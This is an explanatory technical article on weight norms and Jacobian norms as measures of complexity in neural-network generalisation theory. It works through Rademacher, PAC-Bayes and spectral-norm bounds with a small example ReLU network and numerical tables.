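# Weight norms and Jacobian norms as measures of complexity for generalisation in neural networks

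## What are weight norms and Jacobian norms, and what are they meant to measure?

A neural network passes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, through a series of layers to produce an output, such as a score for each possible label. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. A weight norm is a single number that measures the size of such a matrix, while a Jacobian norm measures how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Machine learning theorists use both as measures of complexity, in the hope that a network with small norms will do about as well on new data as on its training data.

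### Why counting parameters fails

The *generalisation gap* is a model's error on new data minus its error on the training data. Researchers estimate it with a held-out test set because they can't test a model on all possible new data. *Capacity* is a property of a class of models, such as all the networks an architecture can express, and measures how wide a variety of patterns, including noise, the class can fit. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, express capacity as roughly the largest number of randomly labelled examples on which some model in the class still reaches a small training error.

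In classical theory, if the capacity of a class is small relative to the number of training examples, then with high probability every model in the class has a small generalisation gap, including the one the training algorithm returns. A standard measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For ReLU networks (defined below), it grows roughly as the number of weights times the number of layers, so the parameter count looked like a reasonable stand-in for capacity.

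The experiment that did most to discredit it comes from Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained a network with 1,649,402 parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, which gave the network about 33 parameters per photograph. Without the usual measures against overfitting, it fitted the training set perfectly and labelled 85.75% of the test photographs correctly. They then replaced every training label with one drawn at random and trained the same architecture again. It still reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing would give. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels without any retuning.

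The two CIFAR-10 runs used the same architecture, parameter count and optimiser, yet the generalisation gap was about 14 points in one and 90 in the other. A measure that depends only on the architecture gives both networks the same value, so it cannot explain the difference. Fitting noise does not require an especially large network either. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct points in d dimensions, which is about 102,000 weights for their CIFAR-10 images.

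A low parameter count can mislead too. The family of curves sin(αx) has one parameter but infinite VC dimension. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, use this old example to argue that a parameter count describes a particular way of writing a class down. Bigger networks often generalise better. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained 2,160 networks to perfect training accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the one with the best test performance had the maximum parameter count.

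For large language models, it is less obvious that parameters outnumber data. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, put the most compute-efficient ratio at about one parameter per 20 training tokens (words or pieces of words). But tokens from the same document are not independent, and the same models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents.

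### What a norm offers instead

Theorists had long bounded the capacity of linear models by the length of the weight vector, regardless of how many weights it had. The same approach extends to neural networks. Suppose some norm of a trained network's weights is 20. The class of all networks with that architecture and a norm of at most 20 is much smaller than the full class, and if its capacity is small, the resulting generalisation guarantee applies to the trained network. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that the theorem is still about a class, and that the individual network's norm only determines which class. Such results are called norm-based bounds, and *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) describes weight-matrix norms as one of the simplest ways to characterise how simple a learned function is. These bounds are attractive because they need not depend on width.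 *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews analyses in which layers may be arbitrarily wide as long as the norms and the depth meet certain conditions.

*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) gives one reason why small weights should mean a simple function. It proves that, for looped networks (networks that apply their layers repeatedly) with fixed-precision weights, the smallest weight norm needed to compute a function is asymptotically equivalent to the length of the shortest program for that function, divided by the logarithm of that length. Training does not necessarily find weights with this smallest norm.

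Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, disputes that there is a puzzle here. He reproduces the random-label result with a Gaussian process, a much older kind of model. He also shows that a polynomial of degree 150, with a penalty that grows with the order of each term, gives sensible fits to structured data and can still fit pure noise. He recommends combining a very flexible model class with a mild preference for simple solutions. His examples show that the ability to fit noise doesn't rule out generalising, but they don't establish which preference trained networks actually have, or whether a small weight norm describes it well. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that calling the preferred solutions "simple" does not explain why they suit the data.

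### A small ReLU network

The network takes an input vector x and has weight matrices W₁, W₂, …. The first layer computes z₁ = W₁x, whose entries are the *pre-activations*, one per hidden unit. Each unit then applies the *ReLU* function max(0, z), which keeps positive values and sets the rest to zero. The next layer multiplies the result by W₂, and so on. The last layer applies its matrix without a ReLU. Many networks also add a constant, the bias, to each pre-activation. A unit is *active* on an input if its pre-activation is positive and *inactive* otherwise. The *activation pattern* of an input is the list of which units are active.

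The example throughout is a network with two inputs, four hidden units, one output and no biases. The table gives its weights and what happens at the input (1, 1).

| Hidden unit | Incoming weights | Output weight | Pre-activation at (1, 1) | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0) | 1 | 3 | active |
| 2 | (0, 4) | 1 | 4 | active |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | 2 | −1 | inactive |
| 4 | (0, −5) | 1 | −5 | inactive |

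The output is 1·3 + 1·4 = 7. Units 3 and 4 contribute nothing at this input, although unit 4 has the largest incoming weight in the network.

### Measuring the weights

The *Frobenius norm* of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the first layer this is √(9 + 16 + 1 + 25) = √51, about 7.14, and for the output layer √(1 + 1 + 4 + 1) = √7, about 2.65. Their product is 18.9.

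The *spectral norm* is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector, and it never exceeds the matrix's Frobenius norm. The first layer sends (1, 0) to (3, 0, −1, 0), which has length √10, and (0, 1) to (0, 4, 0, −5), which has length √41. These two images are perpendicular, so no input is stretched by a larger factor than (0, 1), and the layer's spectral norm is √41, about 6.40. The output layer is a single row, so its spectral norm equals its Frobenius norm, 2.65. The product of the spectral norms is 6.40 × 2.65 ≈ 16.9.

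Multiplying the layers' spectral norms makes sense because each layer can stretch a change that earlier layers have already stretched. Moving the input by a distance of 1 moves the pre-activations by at most 6.40. ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, and the output layer multiplies it by at most 2.65. So the output moves at most 16.9 times as far as the input, wherever the input lies. The largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs is the network's *Lipschitz constant*. The product of spectral norms is an upper bound on it, but may be far above the true value.

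A *path norm* multiplies the weights along each route from input to output, then sums a power of those products. In the example, squaring the products and taking the square root of their sum gives √(3² + 4² + 2² + 5²), about 7.3 (routes through a zero weight add nothing).

### Measuring the response to the input

The *input-output Jacobian* is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, evaluated at a given input x. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) derives it from a Taylor expansion. Adding a small vector δ to x changes the output by approximately Jδ, where J is the Jacobian at x. For a ReLU network the approximation is exact until some unit switches between active and inactive. In the example, the output equals 3x₁ + 4x₂ as long as both inputs are positive, so the Jacobian at (1, 1) is (3, 4) and its norm is 5. Moving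 to (1.1, 0.9) changes the output by 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, from 7 to 6.9. In general, the Jacobian of a ReLU network is the product of the weight matrices with the rows of inactive units set to zero, which is why its norm can be much smaller than the product of the matrices' norms. In the example, the Jacobian norm is 5 and the product of the norms is 16.9.

The two norms of a Jacobian correspond to two different kinds of disturbance. Suppose first that every input coordinate receives independent random noise with mean zero and variance s². The change in output i is the sum over j of Jᵢⱼδⱼ. Squaring this sum produces squared terms, Jᵢⱼ²δⱼ², and mixed terms, JᵢⱼJᵢₖδⱼδₖ. On average the mixed terms vanish, because the noise in one coordinate is unrelated to the noise in another, and each δⱼ² averages to s². Adding up over all outputs leaves

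average squared output change ≈ s² × (sum of all squared entries of J),

and the sum in brackets is the squared Frobenius norm. Novak and colleagues give this derivation as their reason for using the Frobenius norm as a measure of average sensitivity. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each input produces output changes with a standard deviation of 0.05.

If someone chooses a disturbance of fixed length to change the output as much as possible, the relevant measure is the spectral norm, which is defined as the largest stretch. At (1, 1), the worst step of length 1 points along (0.6, 0.8) and changes the output at a rate of 5 units per unit of input. A step along (0.8, −0.6) has no effect.

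Both norms equal 5 for this one-row Jacobian, which can hide the difference between random noise and a worst-case step. The noise above has variance s² in every coordinate, so its total length grows with the number of inputs. For steps of equal length, a random direction changes the example's output at a typical rate of about 3.5, against 5 for the worst direction. If the input is a 32 by 32 colour photograph, which has 3,072 inputs, and there is a single output, the worst direction changes the output about 55 times as much as a typical random one. The norms can differ when there are several outputs. At (1, 1), the Jacobian of the four hidden units with respect to the input has rows (3, 0), (0, 4), (0, 0) and (0, 0), so its Frobenius norm is 5 and its spectral norm is 4. A matrix like this, between two layers inside the network, is called an *interlayer Jacobian*.

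"Jacobian" can refer to different matrices. Hoffman and colleagues differentiate the raw scores, while Novak and colleagues differentiate the class probabilities computed from the scores, so the Jacobian norms in the two papers are not comparable. The *parameter Jacobian* is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and it measures how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights when the input is fixed.

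### The vocabulary of the bounds

The *margin* on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If a photograph of a cat gets 7 for "cat" and 2 for the runner-up, "dog", the margin is 5. Neyshabur and colleagues point out that dividing every weight of a network without biases by ten shrinks all its norms but doesn't change which class it picks for any input. Also, once the network classifies every training example correctly, the usual loss keeps falling as the scores grow, so the weights keep growing for as long as training continues. Comparing raw norms would therefore partly compare training times. Dividing the norms by the margin corrects for the scale of the weights.

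*Rademacher complexity* measures capacity by a test with random signs. Take n inputs, give each a random plus or minus sign, and find the function in the class whose outputs agree best with the signs. Its average over many draws of the signs is the Rademacher complexity:

average over σ of [ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ].

For functions with outputs of ±1, a class that can match every pattern of signs has a Rademacher complexity of 1, while a class with a single function has a complexity of 0 because a fixed function has no correlation with random signs on average. The random-label experiment is almost the same test, and Zhang and colleagues concluded from it that the Rademacher complexity of unrestricted networks must be close to 1, which makes any bound built on it useless. Restricting the class by a norm is an attempt to lower its complexity.

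A *PAC-Bayes bound* takes another route. Fix a probability distribution P over weights before seeing the data. After training, choose a second distribution Q, for instance a cloud around the trained weights. In the form that Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, use, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m training examples:

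test error of Q ≤ training error of Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + log(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1)) ).

Here KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much Q differs from P. The error of Q is the average error of networks drawn from it. With 50,000 examples, a divergence of 10,000 adds about 0.32 to the training error, and a divergence of 100,000 adds about 1.

An added term of 1 makes the bound *vacuous*, meaning that it allows an error rate of 100% or more. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten training digits of 28 by 28 pixels, Dziugaite and Roy noted that classical bounds based on network size are already vacuous with 72 units in the first layer. They were more surprised to find that the best norm-based Rademacher bounds of the time were vacuous on real trained networks. By optimising Q directly, they obtained PAC-Bayes bounds of 16–22% on a two-class version of MNIST, where the error on held-out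 data was about 3%. The method has since been applied to much larger models, and Wilson cites non-vacuous bounds for models with billions of parameters. However, *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) still lists classical bounds and many standard PAC-Bayes bounds on weights as often vacuous for modern networks.

### Bound, predictor, penalty

Claims that a norm "controls" generalisation can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

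A norm can appear as a term in a proven bound, as above. The bound holds if the proof's assumptions do, but it may be too large to be useful. Even a vacuous bound can rank networks correctly. If it is 400% for one network and 700% for another, the first may well generalise better.

That ordering matters when a norm is used as a predictor across trained networks. Testing the predictor requires no proof, only training many networks, computing the norm of each, and checking whether smaller norms go with smaller generalisation gaps. Neyshabur and colleagues ask that a good measure be lower for networks trained on real labels than on random ones, that it fall as networks get wider and generalise better, and that it track the differences in generalisation between training methods that all reach zero training error.

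A norm can also serve as a penalty, an extra term added to the training loss to keep the norm small. Weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights. Hoffman and colleagues penalise the squared Frobenius norm of the input-output Jacobian. The two penalties are identical for a linear model, because its Jacobian is the weight matrix, but they differ for a deep network.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, argue that a quantity can be useful to penalise during training without being a good predictor of generalisation. Weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights, often improves test performance, yet that sum can change a great deal under rescalings that leave the network's function unchanged. In CIFAR-10 experiments from 2016, weight decay alone raised test accuracy only from 85.75% to 86.03%, and the same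 network could still fit random labels perfectly with weight decay on, which suggests that the penalty does less than its popularity implies.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a smaller norm did not predict a lower test error in a linear setting, where the mathematics is fully understood. Gradient descent started from zero finds the smallest-norm solution that fits the data exactly. On MNIST, that solution had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. When they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to about 390, but the test error halved to 0.6%.

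## How do the norms of the weight matrices bound the generalisation gap?

Norm-based bounds for neural networks go back to the 1990s. Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, showed that the size of a network's weights can matter more for generalisation than their number. The networks in question used sigmoid units, whose activation function is a smooth S-shaped curve instead of a ReLU. Bartlett capped the summed magnitudes of the weights entering each unit at a value A and put no limit on the number of units. An earlier conference version, Bartlett's *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, gives the rate for a network with L layers and d inputs, trained on n examples. Ignoring further logarithms, the error rate on new data exceeds an estimate from the training set by at most about

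(cA)^(L(L+1)/2) × √(log d / n),

where c is a constant. The number of hidden units does not appear.

The training-set estimate is stricter than the training error because it counts the examples that the network gets right by less than some amount γ, as well as those it gets wrong. Requiring this margin removes the number of units from the bound. The VC dimension includes labellings that depend on scores barely above or below zero, and it can be infinite for two-layer networks with small weights and unlimited units. If every score has to clear γ, those labellings no longer count, and the capacity of the class becomes finite.

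Bartlett took the result as support for weight decay and early stopping, since both keep weights small. But the exponent in the bound grows with depth, from 3 for two layers to 55 for ten, and much of the later work tries to reduce that dependence.

### One hidden layer, step by step

The modern argument is easiest to follow for a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output. Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, set it out in a few lines. Hidden unit j has a vector of incoming weights wⱼ and an output weight vⱼ, so the network computes

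f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x).

The n training inputs, x₁ to xₙ, each have length at most B. The aim is to bound the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well such networks can match random signs σᵢ on these inputs.

Start by pulling the length of each weight vector out of the ReLU. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. So if uⱼ is the vector of length 1 that points the same way as wⱼ, then

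f(x) = Σⱼ vⱼ‖wⱼ‖ max(0, uⱼ·x).

All the magnitudes now stand outside the ReLU, and only directions remain inside. The match between the network and the random signs becomes

(1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ f(xᵢ) = Σⱼ vⱼ‖wⱼ‖ × [ (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ max(0, uⱼ·xᵢ) ].

Each square bracket measures how well a single unit with weights of length 1 matches the signs. No bracket can be larger in magnitude than the one for the best possible direction, so the whole sum is at most Σⱼ |vⱼ|‖wⱼ‖ times the best match of a single unit. This step removes the width from the bound, because adding units doesn't raise the bound unless the total weight Σⱼ |vⱼ|‖wⱼ‖ also grows.

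That leaves one unit to bound. Working with magnitudes instead of signed values costs a factor of at most 2. A standard result, the contraction lemma, then allows the ReLU to be dropped, because a function that never increases distances never increases Rademacher complexity. What remains is a linear unit, and the best direction for it is the direction of the vector Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ, so its match with the signs is the length of that vector divided by n. When the squared length is averaged over the random signs, the mixed terms vanish, just as they did for random noise in the input, and the sum of the ‖xᵢ‖² remains. This is at most nB². The average length is thus at most B√n, and dividing by n gives B/√n. Putting the pieces together,

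Rademacher complexity ≤ 2PB/√n,

where P is the largest value that Σⱼ |vⱼ|‖wⱼ‖ takes in the class.

This sum is a path norm, though the version in the first section squared the products before adding them. In the four-unit example network, the incoming weight vectors have lengths 3, 4, 1 and 5 and the output weights are 1, 1, 2 and 1, so the sum is 3 + 4 + 2 + 5 = 14.

To get from here to a generalisation gap, Lei and Xie use a loss for two-class problems that equals 1 when the score has the wrong sign, 0 when it has the right sign and a size of at least 1, and falls in a straight line in between. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap in this loss is at most

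4(P + 1)B/√n + 3√( log(2(P + 1)(P + 2)/δ) / (2n) ),

where P is now the path norm of the trained network itself. The additions of 1 and 2 are the price of not knowing P before training. The proof applies the theorem to a whole list of limits at once, and the trained network falls under the next limit above its own norm. Suppose the example network had come out of training on 50,000 inputs of length at most 1. With δ = 0.05, its gap would be at most 0.27 + 0.03 = 0.30. Adding hidden units changes this figure only if they add to the path norm.

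### How the norms come to multiply

In a deeper network the same idea works one layer at a time. Theorists call it peeling. Take all networks with L layers in which the matrix of layer i has a Frobenius norm of at most Mᵢ. The last matrix multiplies whatever the earlier layers produce, and the best it can do is line up with the signed sum of those outputs. So it contributes a factor of M_L times the length of that sum. Removing the ReLU underneath costs a factor of up to 2. The problem that remains has the same form, with one layer fewer. Repeating the step down to the input gives

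Rademacher complexity ≤ 2^(L−1) × M₁ × M₂ × … × M_L × B/√n.

The norms multiply because each layer's norm factors out of the complexity of the remaining layers. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro proved this bound in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (2015) for networks of any width, including infinite width. They also worked out which norms give a bound that doesn't depend on width. Bounding the Frobenius norms works, and so does bounding the sum of the absolute values of each unit's incoming weights, as in Bartlett's theorem. Bounding the Euclidean norm of each unit's incoming weights does not, because adding units can then raise the capacity without limit.

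The factor 2^(L−1) looks like a by-product of the proof. *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, 2017) supports this view with the example of a network that has a single unit in every layer. Such a network computes the same kind of function as one ReLU unit whose weight vector has been multiplied by all the later weights, so its capacity depends on the product of the weights but not on the number of layers. A satisfactory bound should have the same property.

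They removed most of the factor with a small change to the proof. Before peeling, they pass the quantity to be bounded through an exponential function, and they take the logarithm at the end. The factors of 2 then pile up inside the logarithm, where 2^L becomes L log 2, and tuning a free parameter reduces that to a square root:

Rademacher complexity ≤ (√(2L log 2) + 1) × M₁ × … × M_L × B/√n.

For ten layers the factor in front falls from 512 to 4.7. The product of the norms stays.

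### Spectral norms and the margin

Multiplying spectral norms instead of Frobenius norms usually gives a much smaller product. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, built a bound around it. Like the other bounds for deep networks, it can be put in this form, leaving out constants and logarithms:

test error ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + B × C / (γ√n) + √(log(1/δ)/n).

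Here n is the number of training examples, B the largest input length, γ a margin that one may choose after training, δ the probability that the bound fails, and C a measure of the network's complexity. The original uses the typical input length instead of B, which gives a slightly tighter bound. A larger γ shrinks the middle term but raises the share of examples with margins below γ.

For a network with weight matrices W₁ to W_L and ReLU activations, Bartlett and colleagues' complexity measure is

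C = ‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_L‖ × ( Σᵢ ( ‖Wᵢ − Mᵢ‖₂,₁ / ‖Wᵢ‖ )^(2/3) )^(3/2).

Plain bars mean the spectral norm. The norm with the subscript 2,1 is the sum of the lengths of the units' incoming weight vectors. The Mᵢ are now *reference matrices*, which must be fixed before training. The simplest choice is to set them all to zero. For a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, the suggested choice is the identity matrix, so that the bound grows with the distance from a network that passes its input through unchanged.

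In the example network, the lengths of the first layer's incoming weight vectors add up to 13 and the layer's spectral norm is 6.40, a ratio of 2.03. The output layer has a ratio of 1. With the reference matrices set to zero, the second factor is 4.2, so C is 16.9 × 4.2 ≈ 71. The network's path norm is 14.

The proof counts how many networks a finite list needs so that every network in the class is close to one on the list. Replacing a weight matrix with the nearest one on its layer's list introduces an error, and each later layer can multiply that error by up to its spectral norm. A larger product of spectral norms therefore requires more closely spaced matrices to keep the final error small, which makes the lists longer and the capacity larger. The second factor in C reflects how long the list has to be for each layer.

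The first section divided the norms by the margin because rescaling the weights changes the norms but not the predicted labels. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) uses the same rescaling to show that a bound that divided by the margin without including the norms could be made arbitrarily small by scaling up the weights. In the bound above, the margin and the product of the spectral norms grow by the same factor, which cancels.

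### The PAC-Bayes route

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reached a similar bound with a shorter proof. They add random Gaussian noise to the trained weights and ask how much noise the network tolerates before its outputs move by more than a quarter of the margin. If a matrix Uᵢ is added to each Wᵢ, and no Uᵢ has a spectral norm above 1/L of that of Wᵢ, the output changes by at most

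e × B × ‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_L‖ × Σᵢ ‖Uᵢ‖/‖Wᵢ‖,

where e ≈ 2.718. The product of the spectral norms thus limits how much noise is safe. In a PAC-Bayes bound, more noise means a smaller divergence between the cloud of weights around the trained network and the distribution fixed before training. That divergence is at most the sum of the squared weights divided by twice the noise variance. Inserting the largest safe variance gives, in the notation above and again without logarithms,

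C = L√h × ‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_L‖ × ( Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖_F² / ‖Wᵢ‖² )^(1/2),

where h is the width and the subscript F marks the Frobenius norm. Bartlett and colleagues showed that this is never smaller than their own C, as Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge.

Later PAC-Bayes work has mostly tried to reduce the factors that multiply the product of spectral norms. In *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026) let the noise differ between weights, with less of it in directions to which the output is sensitive. If the output is sensitive to only a few directions in each layer, the number of classes replaces the width h in the bound. For ten classes and a width of 1,000, this lowers the bound by a factor of about ten, but the product of spectral norms remains.

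### Why a better proof does not remove the product

A bound that uses only the norms of the weight matrices must depend on their product. Bartlett and colleagues proved this for ReLU networks by comparing them with linear models. Two ReLU units can pass a number on unchanged, since t = max(0, t) − max(0, −t). A ReLU network with two units per layer can therefore compute a linear function whose weight vector grows in length with the product of the layers' norms. So the class of all networks whose spectral norms have a product of at most r has a Rademacher complexity that grows at least in proportion to r, and any valid bound for the class must grow at least as fast.

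Golowich and colleagues also proved that if only the spectral norms are limited, the Rademacher complexity of the class can be as large as the product of the norms times √h × B/√n, so spectral norms alone can't give a bound that is independent of the width h. Limiting the Frobenius norms instead removes the √h but not the product. For more than one layer, their construction needs an activation function that mixes the coordinates of its input, which a ReLU does not do, so this result applies less directly to ordinary networks than the linear-model argument does.

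Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro showed that with a fixed limit on the total weight norm, the number of training examples needed can grow exponentially with depth. They built small-norm networks that can label the 2^D corners of a D-dimensional cube in any way, using one hidden unit per corner.

Golowich and colleagues found a bound that contains neither width nor depth. It relies on limiting the product of the Frobenius norms. If the network still computes something non-trivial under that limit, at least one weight matrix must be close to rank one. The layers after it then receive roughly a single number, and functions of one variable have low capacity however many layers compute them. But the bound shrinks only with the fourth root of n, and it still contains the product of the Frobenius norms. The paper describes the assumption that this product stays constant as "quite restrictive in practice",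 because a Frobenius norm of 2 in every layer makes the product 2^L.

These lower bounds concern the worst network in a class, and a particular trained network may have a far smaller generalisation gap. A bound that also uses the network's behaviour on its training data, such as the size of its Jacobians there, can avoid the product of the weight matrices' norms.

### Putting numbers in

If a network has ten layers, each with a spectral norm of 2, the product of the norms is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With 50,000 training examples, √n is about 224. If the margin γ equals the input length B, the term B × C/(γ√n) is 1,024/224 ≈ 4.6, which is vacuous even without the other factors in C.

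At the start of training, a square weight matrix with h rows typically has independent random entries with mean 0 and variance 1/h. Its spectral norm is close to 2 when h is large. Its Frobenius norm is close to √h, because its h² squared entries average 1/h each. For a width of 1,000, the Frobenius norm is about 32, and the product of the Frobenius norms of ten such layers is about 10¹⁵.

The table gives the value of the middle term for a network with ten square layers of width 1,000 and a sample of 50,000 examples, with B = γ and without constants and logarithms. In the favourable case, each matrix has a single non-zero weight of 2. The last row is the VC bound, which depends on the number of layers and units but not on the values of the weights.

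| Bound | One non-zero weight per layer | Random matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues, 2015 (Frobenius, factor 2^(L−1)) | 2,300 | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Golowich and colleagues (Frobenius, factor √L) | 14 | 1 × 10¹³ |
| Bartlett and colleagues (spectral) | 145 | 72,000 |
| Neyshabur and colleagues, 2017 (PAC-Bayes) | 4,600 | 72,000 |
| VC bound | 45 | 45 |

Every entry is above 1. For random matrices, each norm-based bound is also far worse than the VC bound it was meant to replace.

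A larger margin helps only up to a point, because no score can exceed B times the product of the spectral norms. At best, the margin cancels the factor of 1,024, which would reduce the spectral bounds for random matrices to about 71, still above 45. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro show that even with the largest possible margin, their bound beats the VC bound only if each matrix's Frobenius norm is well below √(h/L) times its spectral norm. That requires some structure in the weights, such as many similar units or a few dominant directions, which they note can't be expected of unstructured random matrices. Depth alone is also a problem, because the second factor in Bartlett and colleagues' C is at least L^(3/2). With 50,000 examples, their bound becomes vacuous at around 37 layers even if the margin cancels the product of the spectral norms.

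### Measuring distance from the starting point

The large norms in the random-matrix column come entirely from the random initial weights, which contain no information about the training data. The path norm can also be large before training. Suppose a network with one hidden layer of width h starts with incoming weight vectors of length about 1 and output weights of about 1/√h, a common choice in theoretical work. Its path norm is then about √h, which is 512 at a width of 262,144. With 13,007 training examples, the one-hidden-layer bound is 4 × 512/114 ≈ 18 before training has begun.

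One remedy is to measure how far the weights have moved from their starting values. The starting values are fixed before training, so a bound can take them as given. Gradient descent often leaves the hidden weights of wide networks close to where they began, so the distance moved can be much smaller than the norm of the weights. One can already measure this distance in Bartlett and colleagues' bound by using the starting weights as the reference matrices Mᵢ. But the reference matrices appear only in the second factor of C, so the product of the full spectral norms remains. The 2,1 norm of the change can also be √h times its Frobenius norm.

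For networks with one hidden layer, *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) proves a bound that depends on the distance from the starting weights and not on the network's size, but it holds only for smooth activation functions, which excludes the ReLU. The paper also proves a result for deep networks, with norms measured from zero, that uses the Frobenius norm of only the first layer and the product of the spectral norms of the others. That result builds on one for a simpler class, where the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the square of B/ε. Here B is the limit on the norm and ε is the acceptable error.

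Lei and Xie's bound, from April 2026, covers the ReLU and every other activation function with a bounded slope. It applies to the path norm of the change in the weights. Write wⱼ⁰ for the starting weights of unit j, and split the unit's contribution in two:

vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x) = vⱼ max(0, wⱼ⁰·x) + vⱼ [ max(0, wⱼ·x) − max(0, wⱼ⁰·x) ].

The first part is a linear model, because its ReLU outputs are fixed before training and only vⱼ varies. In the second part, the term in square brackets has absolute value at most ‖wⱼ − wⱼ⁰‖ × ‖x‖, because a ReLU never increases distances. A unit that started at (0, −4.9) and ended at (0, −5) therefore contributes 0.1 times its output weight, compared with 5 times in the ordinary path norm.

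The derivation for the ordinary path norm breaks down at this point. It relied on pulling the length of wⱼ out of the ReLU, and the distance moved can't be pulled out of the bracket in the same way. Lei and Xie instead sort the units into groups according to how far they moved, with the distance doubling from one group to the next, and bound the ratio of the bracket to the distance within each group. Combining all the groups and units adds only a factor that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the width. For a single output the result, without logarithms and constants, is

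gap ≤ (‖v‖/n) × √( Σⱼ Σᵢ max(0, wⱼ⁰·xᵢ)² ) + (B/√n) × Σⱼ |vⱼ|‖wⱼ − wⱼ⁰‖ + √(log(1/δ)/n),

where ‖v‖ is the length of the vector of output weights. The path norm in the middle term is never larger than ‖v‖ times the Frobenius norm of the whole change, which earlier bounds used. It can be much smaller. If all the output weights are equal and only one unit has moved, the path norm is smaller by a factor of √h. Lei and Xie also prove a lower bound that matches their upper bound for the class up to a logarithmic factor, so there is little left to gain from a better proof for networks described in this way.

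They then computed the bound, constants included, for networks trained to tell the digit 1 from the digit 7 in MNIST (13,007 training images) or aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10 (10,000 images). The networks had one hidden layer of ReLU units, with between 64 and 262,144 units for MNIST and up to 131,072 for CIFAR-10. The widest MNIST network had more than 200 million weights. They scaled all inputs to length 1 and ran each setting with five random seeds. The path norm of the change hardly grew with width and was much smaller than the ordinary path norm. The new bound stayed below 1 in every setting. None of the other bounds they computed did, including those of Golowich and colleagues and of Bartlett and colleagues, and the PAC-Bayes bound.

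This is progress on the vacuousness problem, though the tasks were easy and the training was short. Training stopped once the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 passes through the data for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10. Stopping early helps keep the weights near their starting point, and networks trained for much longer might move further. On a task with two equally common classes, guessing already gives an error of one half, so a bound must be well below 1 to be informative about accuracy. Whether the bound improves with more data is a separate question, which depends on how the distance moved changes as the training set grows.

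The theorem's largest restriction is that it covers only networks with one hidden layer. In these networks, a change in the hidden weights reaches the output only through the output weights, which the path norm accounts for exactly. In a deep network, the change passes through further weight matrices, each of which may stretch it. Bounding that stretch by norms brings back the product of the matrices' norms. Measuring the weights from their starting values does little to shrink this product, because random starting matrices with a spectral norm of 2 already give a factor of 1,024 over ten layers.

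## How does the number of active units affect the Jacobian norm?

Inactive units contribute nothing to a ReLU network's Jacobian, so fewer active units often mean a smaller Jacobian norm. But the norm also depends on the size of the active units' weights and on whether the units' contributions add up or cancel.

### Setting the rows of inactive units to zero

For each hidden layer l, let Dₗ(x) be a matrix with zeros everywhere except on its diagonal, which has a 1 for every unit that is active at the input x and a 0 for every inactive one. Multiplying a weight matrix by Dₗ(x) from the left sets the rows of the inactive units to zero. A ReLU does the same to a vector of pre-activations, so a network with L weight matrices and no biases computes

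f(x) = W_L D_(L−1)(x) W_(L−1) … D₁(x) W₁ x.

If no pre-activation is exactly zero, a small enough step away from x changes none of their signs. The matrices Dₗ then stay the same and the network acts as a fixed linear map, whose matrix is the Jacobian:

J(x) = W_L D_(L−1)(x) W_(L−1) … D₁(x) W₁.

*LipBaB* (2021), which computes the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network, uses this formula. In numerical checks, *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) found that the formula agreed to within 4 × 10⁻¹¹ with Jacobians estimated from small changes in the input. Biases affect which units are active and add a constant to the output, but they do not change the formula for the Jacobian.

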